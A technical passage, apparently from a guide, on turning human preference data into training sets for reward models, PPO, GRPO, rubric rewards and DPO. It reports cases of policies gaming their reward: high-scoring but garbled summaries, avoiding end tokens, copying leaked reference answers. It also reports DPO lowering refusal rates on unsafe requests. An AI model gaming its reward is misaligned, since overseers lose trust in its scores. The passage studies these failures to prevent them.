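A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The four responses in the bread record give six, which their mean ratings decide as follows:

- A beats C and D
- B beats C and D
- D beats C
- A and B tie.

If the loss can't handle ties, the tied pair is dropped and five pairs remain. C appears in three of them and is the rejected response each time, while D is rejected twice and chosen once.

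The six pairs that come from ranking four responses are not independent observations. Six separate yes-or-no choices could come out in 64 ways, but four responses can be ranked in only 24 ways, since someone who ranks B above D and D above C has already ranked B above C. The pairs also reuse the same few texts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this repetition caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass, fitting its training pairs at the expense of new ones.

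Their explanation is that each response takes part in up to K − 1 separate updates. Reward models tend to overfit after one pass through the data anyway. With nine responses per prompt, one pass over the shuffled pairs shows the model each response eight times. In the bread record, three separate updates would lower C's score, and the model could simply learn to recognise C's 60 tokens.

The researchers therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. The model scores each response once, and all the score differences go into one update. Validation accuracy improved greatly. This also saves computation, because the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain 72 texts but only nine different ones. The loss is the average over a prompt's pairs, so every prompt has the same weight. In an ordinary file with one pair per row, a ranking of nine would count six times as much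 as a ranking of four.

TRL's format has one pair per row, and its trainer shuffles the rows by default. A converter that writes every pair from a ranking in this format recreates the arrangement that failed for InstructGPT. The trainer also makes three passes through the data by default. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a single pass as the most common practice, however, and Wang and colleagues found that more than one pass over their pairs led to overfitting. With ranked data, it is safer to train for one pass and either write custom batching code or keep fewer pairs per prompt.

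OpenAI also tested whether such models learn more than the tastes of particular labellers. It divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for higher accuracy.

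### Keeping the strength of a preference

The ordinary loss treats A against C, with mean ratings 2 points apart, the same as D against C, which are 0.67 apart. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred a response, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta used these grades to set a margin m in the loss:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m).

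With a margin of m = 2, the chosen response has to score 2 points higher than the rejected one to reach a loss of 0.69, the loss that equal scores would have without the margin. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference. It also found that a larger margin improved accuracy on these pairs further and split the scores into a very high and a very low group.

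Adding a margin to the loss means that the scores no longer estimate what share of people prefer the chosen response, although they still rank the responses correctly. Suppose 88% of people prefer the chosen response, which corresponds to a true score difference of 2. With a margin of 2, the loss is lowest at a difference of 4, which would mean that 98% prefer it.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that UltraRM, another reward model, used the same kind of margin. The converter stores the margin in an extra column. Hugging Face's sample code subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, which gives 2 for A against C and 0.67 for D against C. Swift, another training library, also reads the margin from the dataset. The right margin size depends on the rating scale, so ratings from 1 to 10 would need smaller multipliers than ratings from 1 to 5.

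Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the whole loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data, except that all three copies fall in the same update. The next table gives the slopes of the three losses, which show how strongly each one pushes the scores apart, for a pair in which annotators rated the chosen response "much better".

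| Chosen response's current lead | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Loss multiplied by 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The margin mostly strengthens the training signal from pairs the model already orders correctly, while multiplication strengthens it for pairs the model orders incorrectly. Wang and colleagues also expect multiplication to reduce the influence of annotation errors, since people probably make more mistakes when the difference between responses is slight.

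### Ratings or pairs

A project that has ratings can use regression, which trains the model to predict the ratings instead of comparing pairs. Each response becomes one row with its rating as the target, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The bread record gives four rows with targets of 4.33, 4.33, 2.33 and 3.00. If the model predicts 4 for A, the loss is 0.11. Regression can use responses with equal ratings, such as A and B, and a response that has no other response to compare it with.

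The shared-prompt rule doesn't apply either. The model is supposed to learn a(x), because answers to a hard question may all deserve low ratings. Its scores therefore have an absolute meaning, so a project can use them to select every answer above 4 for supervised fine-tuning. But differences in how annotators use the scale harm regression more than training on comparisons, because annotators who give different ratings may still prefer the same response.

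Wang and colleagues had both ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses, so they could compare the two approaches. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. A model trained by regression on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0, and one that also predicted four other attributes scored 92.4. The direct comparisons gave the following results.

| Loss on the pairs | Pairs only | Regression first, then pairs |
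|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the best pairwise model performed almost equally well, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between them matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of preference. Training with regression first and then on pairs worked best. The reverse order scored only 92.2, perhaps because the pairwise model's scores were far outside the range of the ratings.

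The differences are small for a benchmark of this size, where chance alone can move a score by about half a point, and the team chose among saved versions of each model partly by their RewardBench scores. The "matched" data also differed in amount. The pairwise models made one pass over 6,766 pairs, because the team had dropped ties and wide disagreements. The regression models made two passes over the original ratings dataset of more than 10,000 prompts, and training them took three times as much computation.

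Cleaning the labels had about as much effect as the choice of loss. Restoring the pairs with widely spread judgements lowered the best combined model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotation instead of the three closest lowered it to 92.3.

The team also converted the original ratings into pairs, like those in the bread record, and continued training the regression model on them. The model scored 92.9, no better than the 93.0 it started with, whereas training on direct comparisons raised its score to 93.7. This makes sense because the converted pairs contain nothing the model hadn't already learned from the ratings. For a record whose pairs all come from ratings, regression is the simpler choice, and a project with the budget for more annotation should ask people to compare responses directly.

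The pairwise loss cannot represent a judgement that both responses are bad. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both responses as invalid, using the code −100, and excluded those marks. If a converter left them in, averaging −100 with scores of 1 and 2 would give about −32, on a scale whose minimum is −3.

### Judge models

A reward model can also be a judge model, which receives the question and both responses in one prompt and generates its verdict as text. Its training data are ordinary chat-completion examples. For the bread record, the user's message would contain the question, A as "Response 1", C as "Response 2" and a request to say which is better. The assistant's message would be "Response 1 is better", with or without reasons. Training uses the next-token loss on the assistant's message, so annotators' written comments can be training text without being converted into scores.

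The verdict needs a fixed form so that a program can find it. *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) includes a typical prompt for an existing model acting as judge. The prompt specifies a short explanation followed by A, B or C, with C meaning a tie. A converter could use the same format for training targets, and a tied pair would then be an ordinary example with the verdict C.

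The explanation should come before the preference, because the model writes from left to right and can't base a preference on reasons it hasn't written yet. People often state their preference first. In 57.6% of the explanations that Wang and colleagues collected, only the opening sentence stated the preference. The team moved this sentence to the end and removed duplicates. They discarded the 7.6% of explanations that never stated a preference, since having a language model add one might introduce errors. About half of the preference statements contained the word "because", so the reasons in those statements still came after the preference.

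Judges can also favour a response because of its position. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of position bias between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude. Their human annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, possibly because they read the second one last or because stronger models had written more of the second responses. A judge can learn this imbalance because its input includes the order of the responses, unlike that of a reward model that scores each response separately.

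The usual remedy is to include every pair twice, once in each order. With C first and A second, the verdict becomes "Response 2 is better". The converter also has to swap the response numbers in the explanation, along with phrases such as "the first answer", which are easy to miss. Both copies belong in the same split, because otherwise the judge could be tested on a comparison it was trained on.

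The table gives the RewardBench scores of the judges that Wang and colleagues trained, again from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0 without this training.

| Training target | Score |
|---|---:|
| Verdict only | 90.0 |
| Preference statement, without the longer explanation | 88.4 |
| Full explanation, up to three per pair | 88.1 |
| The same, without swapped copies | 86.8 |
| Full explanation, one per pair | 86.1 |

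Swapping added 1.3 points, and using several annotators' explanations added 2. But the judge that learned only the verdict outscored the other judges, and it still scored lower than all the regression and pairwise models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more effectively by working out why a response is better than by studying people's explanations. The loss may also contribute, because it is averaged over tokens. An explanation has about 100 words, so the few tokens that decide the verdict make up a small part of the average, and most of the training goes into imitating the annotators' prose.

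These results, published in 2025, come from about 6,600 examples with loosely structured explanations, and the team warns that other data could lead to different conclusions. The judges also learned by copying human explanations. A judge that writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for correct verdicts learns differently, and might benefit from reasoning where these models didn't. Explanations have other uses, such as helping a person check a verdict, but generating one can take hundreds of tokens, while a numerical score takes about as much computation as a single token.

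### Stepwise labels for reasoning

To train a process reward model on Hugging Face's example about 9.8 and 9.11, the converter adds a separator token, such as a line break, after each step. It puts the step's label on the separator, 1 for True and 0 for False, and masks all other tokens. If the model gives a probability p that a step is correct, the loss is −log p for a correct step and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. Some datasets add a third class for neutral steps. An outcome reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines it, is instead trained on one label for the final answer, which the converter copies onto every token of the response. Because the final answer in this example is wrong, even the two correct steps would get the label 0. Hugging Face also calls its ordinary pairwise trainer "outcome-supervised", so the names can be confusing. Stepwise labels record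 whether a step is correct, not whether it helps to solve the problem, so a true but irrelevant remark still gets a 1.

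## Prompts for proximal policy optimisation and later reinforcement learning

Once a project has a reward model, PPO needs only the prompts from the feedback records. The converter keeps a prompt such as "Why does bread go stale?" and leaves out the answers and ratings, because the policy generates its own answers for the reward model to score.

### One step of PPO

PPO trains the policy to increase the reward

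R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, p is the response's probability under the policy, and q is its probability under the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(p/q) over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

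Suppose that, partway through training, the policy answers the bread question in 50 tokens and the reward model scores the answer 1.5. The policy makes this answer about 55 times as probable as the reference model does, so the logarithm of the ratio is about 4. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.2 and the reward is 1.3. The software calculates the penalty token by token and adds the score at the end. A value model also predicts the reward. If it predicted 0.9, the answer did better than expected, and the update makes its tokens more probable. PPO limits this change, commonly by no longer raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the policy generated the answer.

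The penalty doesn't always prevent the policy from producing bad text. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, with β set to 0.05. In two runs with their smallest model (1 billion parameters), the divergence reached about 50 and 85. These runs earned higher rewards than the other runs even after the penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from the best model with 6.9 billion parameters nearly 80% of the time.

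### Where the prompt has to stop

If the converter leaves A in the prompt, the policy continues from the end of A, and the reward model scores A together with the continuation. Most of the score then reflects text that the policy didn't write. The best continuation of a good answer is probably to stop at once, so the policy may learn to write nothing.

If PPO prompts lack the assistant marker, the policy can learn to write it, because responses that begin with the marker probably score higher. When the deployed application supplies the marker, the policy may write a second one.

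The reward model may also come from a different model family than the policy and use different markers. The training program should then extract the plain text of each answer and apply the reward model's own template and tokeniser. Otherwise the reward model may compute its score at a token unlike those used for scoring in its training. The reward model returns a number for any sequence, so this mistake causes no error message. A simple test is to score A and C with the PPO program and compare the results with the scores from the reward model's own evaluation. Tiny differences are harmless and can come from padding, which generation requires on the left of the prompt but reward model training usually puts on the right. Huang and colleagues found that this difference in padding changed the average score by only about 0.0005 for their largest reward model.

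### How the training stages drift apart

Argilla's old training guide uses the same headings for the instruction, background text and response in supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. But its PPO function keeps only the first 500 characters of the background text, while the other two functions keep all of it. For example, the guide's text about Virgin Australia has about 510 characters, so the PPO function would cut it off partway through the list of cities at the end. That would not matter for a question about when the airline started operating.

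In a longer text, the cut could remove the sentence containing the answer. The policy would then have to guess, and the reward model couldn't check the guess because it receives the same shortened text. If the reward model learned from complete texts that short, direct answers are good, it might reward a confident but made-up answer. The example also starts from plain GPT-2 instead of the supervised fine-tuned model that the guide requires, so the penalty would keep the policy close to a model that has not learned to answer questions.

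Huang and colleagues also shortened long posts, but they removed whole paragraphs from the end. With a limit of 512 tokens, one post went from 519 tokens to 449 and still ended with a complete sentence. The policy could write at most 53 tokens, the length of the longest summary in the supervised data, while the preference data contained summaries of up to 169 tokens. The reward model therefore learned partly from summaries longer than the policy could produce.

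Building prompts with one function at every stage prevents cuts like Argilla's. Poolside goes further and runs reinforcement learning through the same software its customers use, including the tools and chat template.

### Unfinished responses

The policy may reach its length limit before it produces an end-of-sequence token. The reward model was trained to score responses at that token, so it has no meaningful score for an unfinished response. Huang and colleagues found that almost all the scores their reward models gave at other positions were negative. In one summary, these scores ranged from about −7 in the middle to 0.24 at the final question mark, while the score at the end token was 0.65. Using the score at the last token would therefore usually penalise an unfinished response, but by an arbitrary amount.

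They instead gave every response without an end token a fixed reward of −1. They suspect that OpenAI did the same, since summaries from the original model always ended within the limit. This gives every response a defined reward and discourages long ones, but −1 is a penalty only if finished responses usually score higher. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave −3.4 to a finished summary from the supervised model. A policy whose summaries score that low could get a higher reward by never producing an end token.

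TRL can subtract a penalty from the score of an unfinished response, and the example command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* sets this penalty to 1. The penalty lowers the reward whatever the usual level of the scores, but TRL still reads the original score at a token the reward model wasn't trained on. EasyDeL, another training library, has an option, off by default, to leave unfinished responses out of the loss for GRPO, the group-based method. This avoids training the policy to be brief because of the length limit, but it also means that responses that run past the limit aren't corrected. Poolside gives a reward of zero when the model runs out of time or steps, the same as for a failed task.

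The limit can favour shorter answers. Argilla's PPO example randomly picks a limit between 32 and 256 tokens for the policy's output. If each limit is equally likely, it cuts off an answer of A's length about 40% of the time and one of B's length 4% of the time. A penalty for unfinished answers would then push the policy towards B's length, although annotators gave A and B the same average rating.

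### Choosing the prompts

PPO can use prompts that have no human feedback. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on three sets: about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 without labels for PPO. The PPO prompts all came from users of OpenAI's API, while labellers wrote some of the prompts in the other two sets. OpenAI took no more than 200 prompts from any user and removed prompts that shared a long opening. It also kept each user's prompts together when splitting the data, because people often send many versions of the same request, and a random split would put some in the training set and others in the test set.

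Reusing prompts is also common. Huang and colleagues generated a million summaries by going through the 116,722 prompts from their supervised data about 8.6 times. Repetition is probably less harmful here than in supervised fine-tuning, because the policy writes a new response each time.

The choice of prompts matters most when the goal is to improve a particular skill. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with 20,000 prompts from different sources and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts, perhaps because the reward model was inaccurate on unfamiliar prompts.

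The researchers then tried to improve the model's general performance by adding mathematics and programming prompts to those from UltraFeedback. They kept the total at about 60,000 prompts and used four reward models, which differed in size and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or several datasets.

| Reward model | GSM8K: UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K: mixed prompts | Average of all tests: UltraFeedback prompts | Average of all tests: mixed prompts |
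|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, several datasets | 51.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, several datasets | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The mixed prompts lowered all four averages slightly and had no consistent effect on mathematics. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough. When they repeated the comparison with a Llama 3 model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. They say only that mixed prompts didn't help, but a fall this large suggests something else went wrong in that run.

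A reward model with a higher benchmark score did not always produce a better policy either. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on several datasets scored 79.8 on RewardBench, compared with 61.0 for the one trained on UltraFeedback alone, but the policies trained with the higher-scoring model did slightly worse.

### Reference answers and tests

While Hugging Face lists PPO as experimental, its trainer for GRPO is in the main part of TRL. GRPO has no value model. It samples several responses to each prompt and judges each by how its reward compares with those of the others. Poolside uses a related method with

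Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ,

where rᵢ is the reward of response i and bᵢ is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, weighted by their length. A positive Aᵢ makes the response more probable. If one of four equally long responses earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one has an A of 1 and each of the others has −1/3.

Responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. But if all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage A is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Prompts that are much too easy or too hard therefore waste computation. Poolside reports that when its model had no specific training in following instructions, over half of the agentic tasks earned no reward because the model broke rules in the system message before any of its code was evaluated.

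Prompts for these methods often come with something to check the answer against. In TRL, the developer can supply a reward function, and the trainer passes it the prompts, the responses and every other column in the dataset. The table shows what these other columns may contain.

| Prompt | Extra field | How the program calculates the reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Which number is larger, 9.8 or 9.11?" | reference answer: 9.8 | compares the final answer with the reference |
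| a request to fix a fault in some code | tests | runs the tests on the new code |
| "Why does bread go stale?" | rubric: a list of criteria | asks a judge model which criteria the answer meets |

A converter written for PPO might mistakenly drop these columns. Writing them into the prompt is also a mistake, because the policy can then copy the reference answer.

Extra fields, such as tests, need checking too. Poolside builds coding tasks from past changes to public software. It keeps a task only if the original change passes the tests and an empty solution fails them, since otherwise the tests don't measure whether the model solved the problem. This check, together with filters for popularity and code quality, left about 30,000 to 60,000 of 236,000 tasks.

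The penalty for departing from the reference model is often much smaller in this kind of training. Hugging Face's settings for reproducing R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with rule-based rewards, use 16 responses per prompt and a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001. The settings for GSPO, a variant of GRPO, remove the penalty. One possible reason is that a program comparing numbers is harder to fool than a learned reward model.

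### Rubrics from preference pairs

The bread question has no single correct answer for a program to check responses against. A rubric divides the judgement into weighted criteria. Suppose "explains what happens to the starch" has weight 3, "says how storage affects staling" has weight 2 and "stays under 50 words" has weight 1. A response that meets only the first two criteria scores 5 out of 6, or 0.83.

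Rubric labels can be turned into preferences by comparing two answers' total scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preferences can't be turned into rubric labels, because a preference doesn't show which criteria either answer met. A person or a model has to add that information.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that writing a separate rubric for each prompt worked better than using one general list, which missed requirements specific to the question. Rubrics written with the help of reference answers also agreed better with human preferences. This suggests keeping a good answer such as A in the record even when the policy will never receive it.

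Several later methods derive rubrics from the preferences. *CDRRM* (2026) generates criteria by contrasting the chosen and rejected answers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with generated images and other media, has a model write five candidate rubrics for each pair. The method checks whether each rubric leads to the same preference as the annotator's, then merges related criteria into a shorter list. During reinforcement learning, a judge uses this list to compare two outputs. The preferred output receives a fixed positive reward, and the other receives a fixed negative reward.

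One plausible criterion for preferring A over C is "has at least 100 words", if A's 120 tokens are about that many. The criterion gives the right preference for this pair, so it would pass a check against this pair alone. The check should therefore include other pairs. In the bread record, annotators also preferred B, with 40 tokens, to C, with 60, so they can't simply have wanted longer answers. An advantage of a rubric is that a person can read such a rule and delete it, whereas a preference for length in a reward model is much harder to see.

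Other methods train a model to write the rubric from the prompt alone, so it can't describe features of the two answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a judge uses the rubric to predict which answer the annotator preferred, and correct predictions earn a reward for both the judge and the rubric writer. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to emotional support conversations, but scores each criterion separately. With s⁺ and s⁻ for the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, a criterion contributes its weight times

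tanh((s⁺ − s⁻) / τ),

after averaging within each group of criteria. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, and τ sets how quickly it approaches those limits. With τ = 1, a lead of 2 points gives 0.96 and a lead of 4 gives almost 1, so one criterion with a huge difference can't outweigh all the others. Both methods could still learn that annotators generally like long answers, if that is true across the dataset.

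A fixed rubric can also become outdated as the policy improves or starts to fail in new ways. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore compares pairs of responses during reinforcement learning and adds new criteria based on their differences. It reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. No annotator has rated these responses, so the new criteria may reflect the judgments of the model that writes them rather than human preferences.

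## Prompt, chosen and rejected texts for direct preference optimisation

For DPO, the question in the bread record becomes the prompt, A the chosen answer and C the rejected one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes the file format for the company's fine-tuning service, which it is winding down. In each line of the file, the `input` field contains the messages and any tools. The `preferred_output` field would hold A and `non_preferred_output` would hold C, each as a single assistant message, which must be the last in the conversation.

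### From the penalised reward to a loss on pairs

PPO maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log(p(y | x) / q(y | x)), where p is the policy and q the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. The best possible policy is

p*(y | x) = q(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. To see why, substitute p* into the average penalised reward, which becomes

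β log Z(x) − β KL(p, p*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimal policy. If β = 0.1 and one response scores 0.5 more than another, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is e⁵, or about 148, times as large under p* as under the reference model.

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But solving the equation for the reward gives

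r(x, y) = β log(p*(y | x) / q(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels, just as the prompt-dependent part of a reward model's score does. Putting the policy p in place of p* gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log(p(y⁺ | x) / q(y⁺ | x)) − β log(p(y⁻ | x) / q(y⁻ | x))).

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If training raises A's log-ratio to 2 and lowers C's to −3, the difference is 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

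The gradient raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. Both changes are weighted by β times the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order, much as in reward modelling. That probability is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 in this example. Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without this weight, and on summarisation the model's output became meaningless. One summary they print mostly repeats the word "when".

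### Which tokens count

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, including the end-of-sequence token. That gives 121 terms for A and 61 for C. The 12 prompt tokens are only context, but counting them would not change the ordinary DPO loss, because they add the same amount to both answers and cancel. The end token doesn't cancel, since it follows a different text in each answer. Without it, the loss would reward any text that begins with A, however long it continued.

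The sum covers every token of the answer, even if the preference concerns only a few. In *Q-Reflector*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether an action on a phone's screen had worked. They used DPO as the last stage, with correct responses as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. Correctness depended only on the final verdict, but the loss also covered the conditions and reasons written before it. Training on a chosen response that reached the right verdict for a poor reason would therefore make that reason more likely too.

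### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios and sets no lower limit on either. Suppose A's log-ratio is −5 and C's is −20. The difference is 15 and the loss is 0.201, lower than the 0.474 above, even though A now has less than 1% of its original probability. In the earlier case, A had become seven times as probable.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the logarithm limits how much raising the chosen answer's probability can add to the difference, but not how much lowering the rejected answer's can. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the first to its maximum of 1 would add only 0.92 to the difference, while lowering the second to 0.01 adds 2.3. Real answers of 100 tokens are so improbable that they are far from this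 limit, but the difference can still grow without the chosen answer becoming more probable if the rejected one's probability falls fast enough.

Such falls occur in real training runs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run that trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. Between the first and the thousandth pass, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected answers fell from −258.9 to −436.9. Practical runs use far fewer than a thousand passes, but the average for the chosen answers had already fallen by 33 by the hundredth pass.

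The lost probability must go to other texts. PPO would sample and score some of those texts, but DPO computes probabilities only for the two stored answers, so its loss does not account for which other texts have become more likely.

This may be harmless. At a log-probability of −247, the model would almost never have written that exact text anyway, and a good paraphrase would serve a user just as well. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO generally lowered token probabilities in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, yet the model's score on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 7.57 to as much as 16.25. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, accept that the effect is probably benign in much general instruction training, but they also found cases where it did serious damage.

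In the simplest experiment, the prompt was a statement and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. Each model was first fine-tuned on the preferred tokens, then trained with DPO on a single prompt with a single pair. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
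|---|---|---:|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes with a leading space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No with a leading space, Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |

In the first row the model still agrees, and only the capital letter or spacing has changed. In the other three, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. The researchers saw similar falls in models trained without the supervised step, so it can't be the only cause.

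### Why similar answers make it worse

A model scores each possible next token by comparing the token's vector, a fixed list of numbers, with its own internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose that the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2). A step in that direction changes the scores by 0 for "No", −5 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained more than either. What "No" and "Never" have in common, their negative meaning, drops out of the difference. (The example leaves out changes to the vectors themselves.)

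Words that both texts share can also cause trouble in longer answers. Suppose an annotator corrects only one word in the middle of C. The loss raises the probability of the next word after the correction and lowers it after the mistake. If the model gives that next word a probability of 0.9 after the correction and 0.7 after the mistake, the upward push on its score is proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the downward push to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The internal states at the two positions are nearly the same, so the pushes mostly act on the same numbers, and the larger downward push makes the word less likely in both texts.

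Similar wording alone turned out to be a poor predictor, however. Razin and colleagues measured similarity with the model's internal states instead. If h⁺ is the sum of these states over the chosen answer and h⁻ the sum over the rejected one, their score is

h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖².

They trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different levels of this score. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and at the lowest scores it rose. They also sorted the pairs by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other), which an earlier paper had suggested as the warning sign, and the probability rose at almost every level. A converter that only removes pairs with nearly the same wording may therefore miss most of the pairs that cause the drop.

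Their safety experiment shows a possible consequence with real data. They sampled two answers to each unsafe request in SORRY-Bench from the model they were about to train, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. DPO training on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out requests. They were training the models only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops.

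### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to remove the harmful pairs. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a large loss, although most of these pairs compared one refusal with another and provided little information about safety.

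The alternative is to change the loss. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. As Cho and colleagues describe it, the loss subtracts a penalty from the difference in implicit rewards whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

λ max(0, −β log(p(y⁺ | x) / q(y⁺ | x))).

Cho and colleagues object that the rejected answer's probability can still fall far enough to outweigh this penalty. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability of the rejected answer with a mixture, λp(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ)q(y⁻ | x). The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)q(y⁻ | x), which limits how much lowering the rejected answer's probability can reduce the loss. Here are the three losses with β = 0.1 and illustrative values of λ = 5 for DPO-Positive and λ = 0.5 for Bounded-DPO.

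| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | DPO | DPO-Positive | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| +2, −3 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.570 |
| −5, −20 | 0.201 | 1.313 | 0.932 |
| −5, −60 | 0.004 | 0.049 | 0.932 |

DPO-Positive gives the first row a lower loss than the second, but its loss is almost zero in the third, where the chosen answer is no more likely than in the second. Bounded-DPO gives the first row the lowest loss. Cho and colleagues prove that, with a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, the chosen answer's probability stays at or above 1 − λ times its original value, which would be half in this example. This guarantee doesn't extend to a dataset of many pairs, though they report that Bounded-DPO outperformed the other methods in their experiments.

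A simpler change is to add the next-token loss on the chosen answer, with a weight α. In the safety experiment this prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusals more. Cho and colleagues warn that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term raises the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and may move the policy far from the reference model. That figure assumes the added loss is a sum over tokens. If the software averages it over A's 121 tokens, the weight per token is about 0.008, well below DPO's initial 0.05. Two projects that both report α = 1 may therefore be training quite differently.

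Researchers keep proposing new losses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the derivation with other measures. *ACPO* (2026), for models that also process images, applies most of the training pressure to the rejected answer. In its experiments, the chosen answer's implicit reward held steady, while under ordinary DPO it rose at first, then declined markedly after step 1,000. For anyone converting the data, dropping pairs in which both answers do the same thing is probably an easier first step, since it works with any of these losses.

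### Recovering the prompt from two full texts

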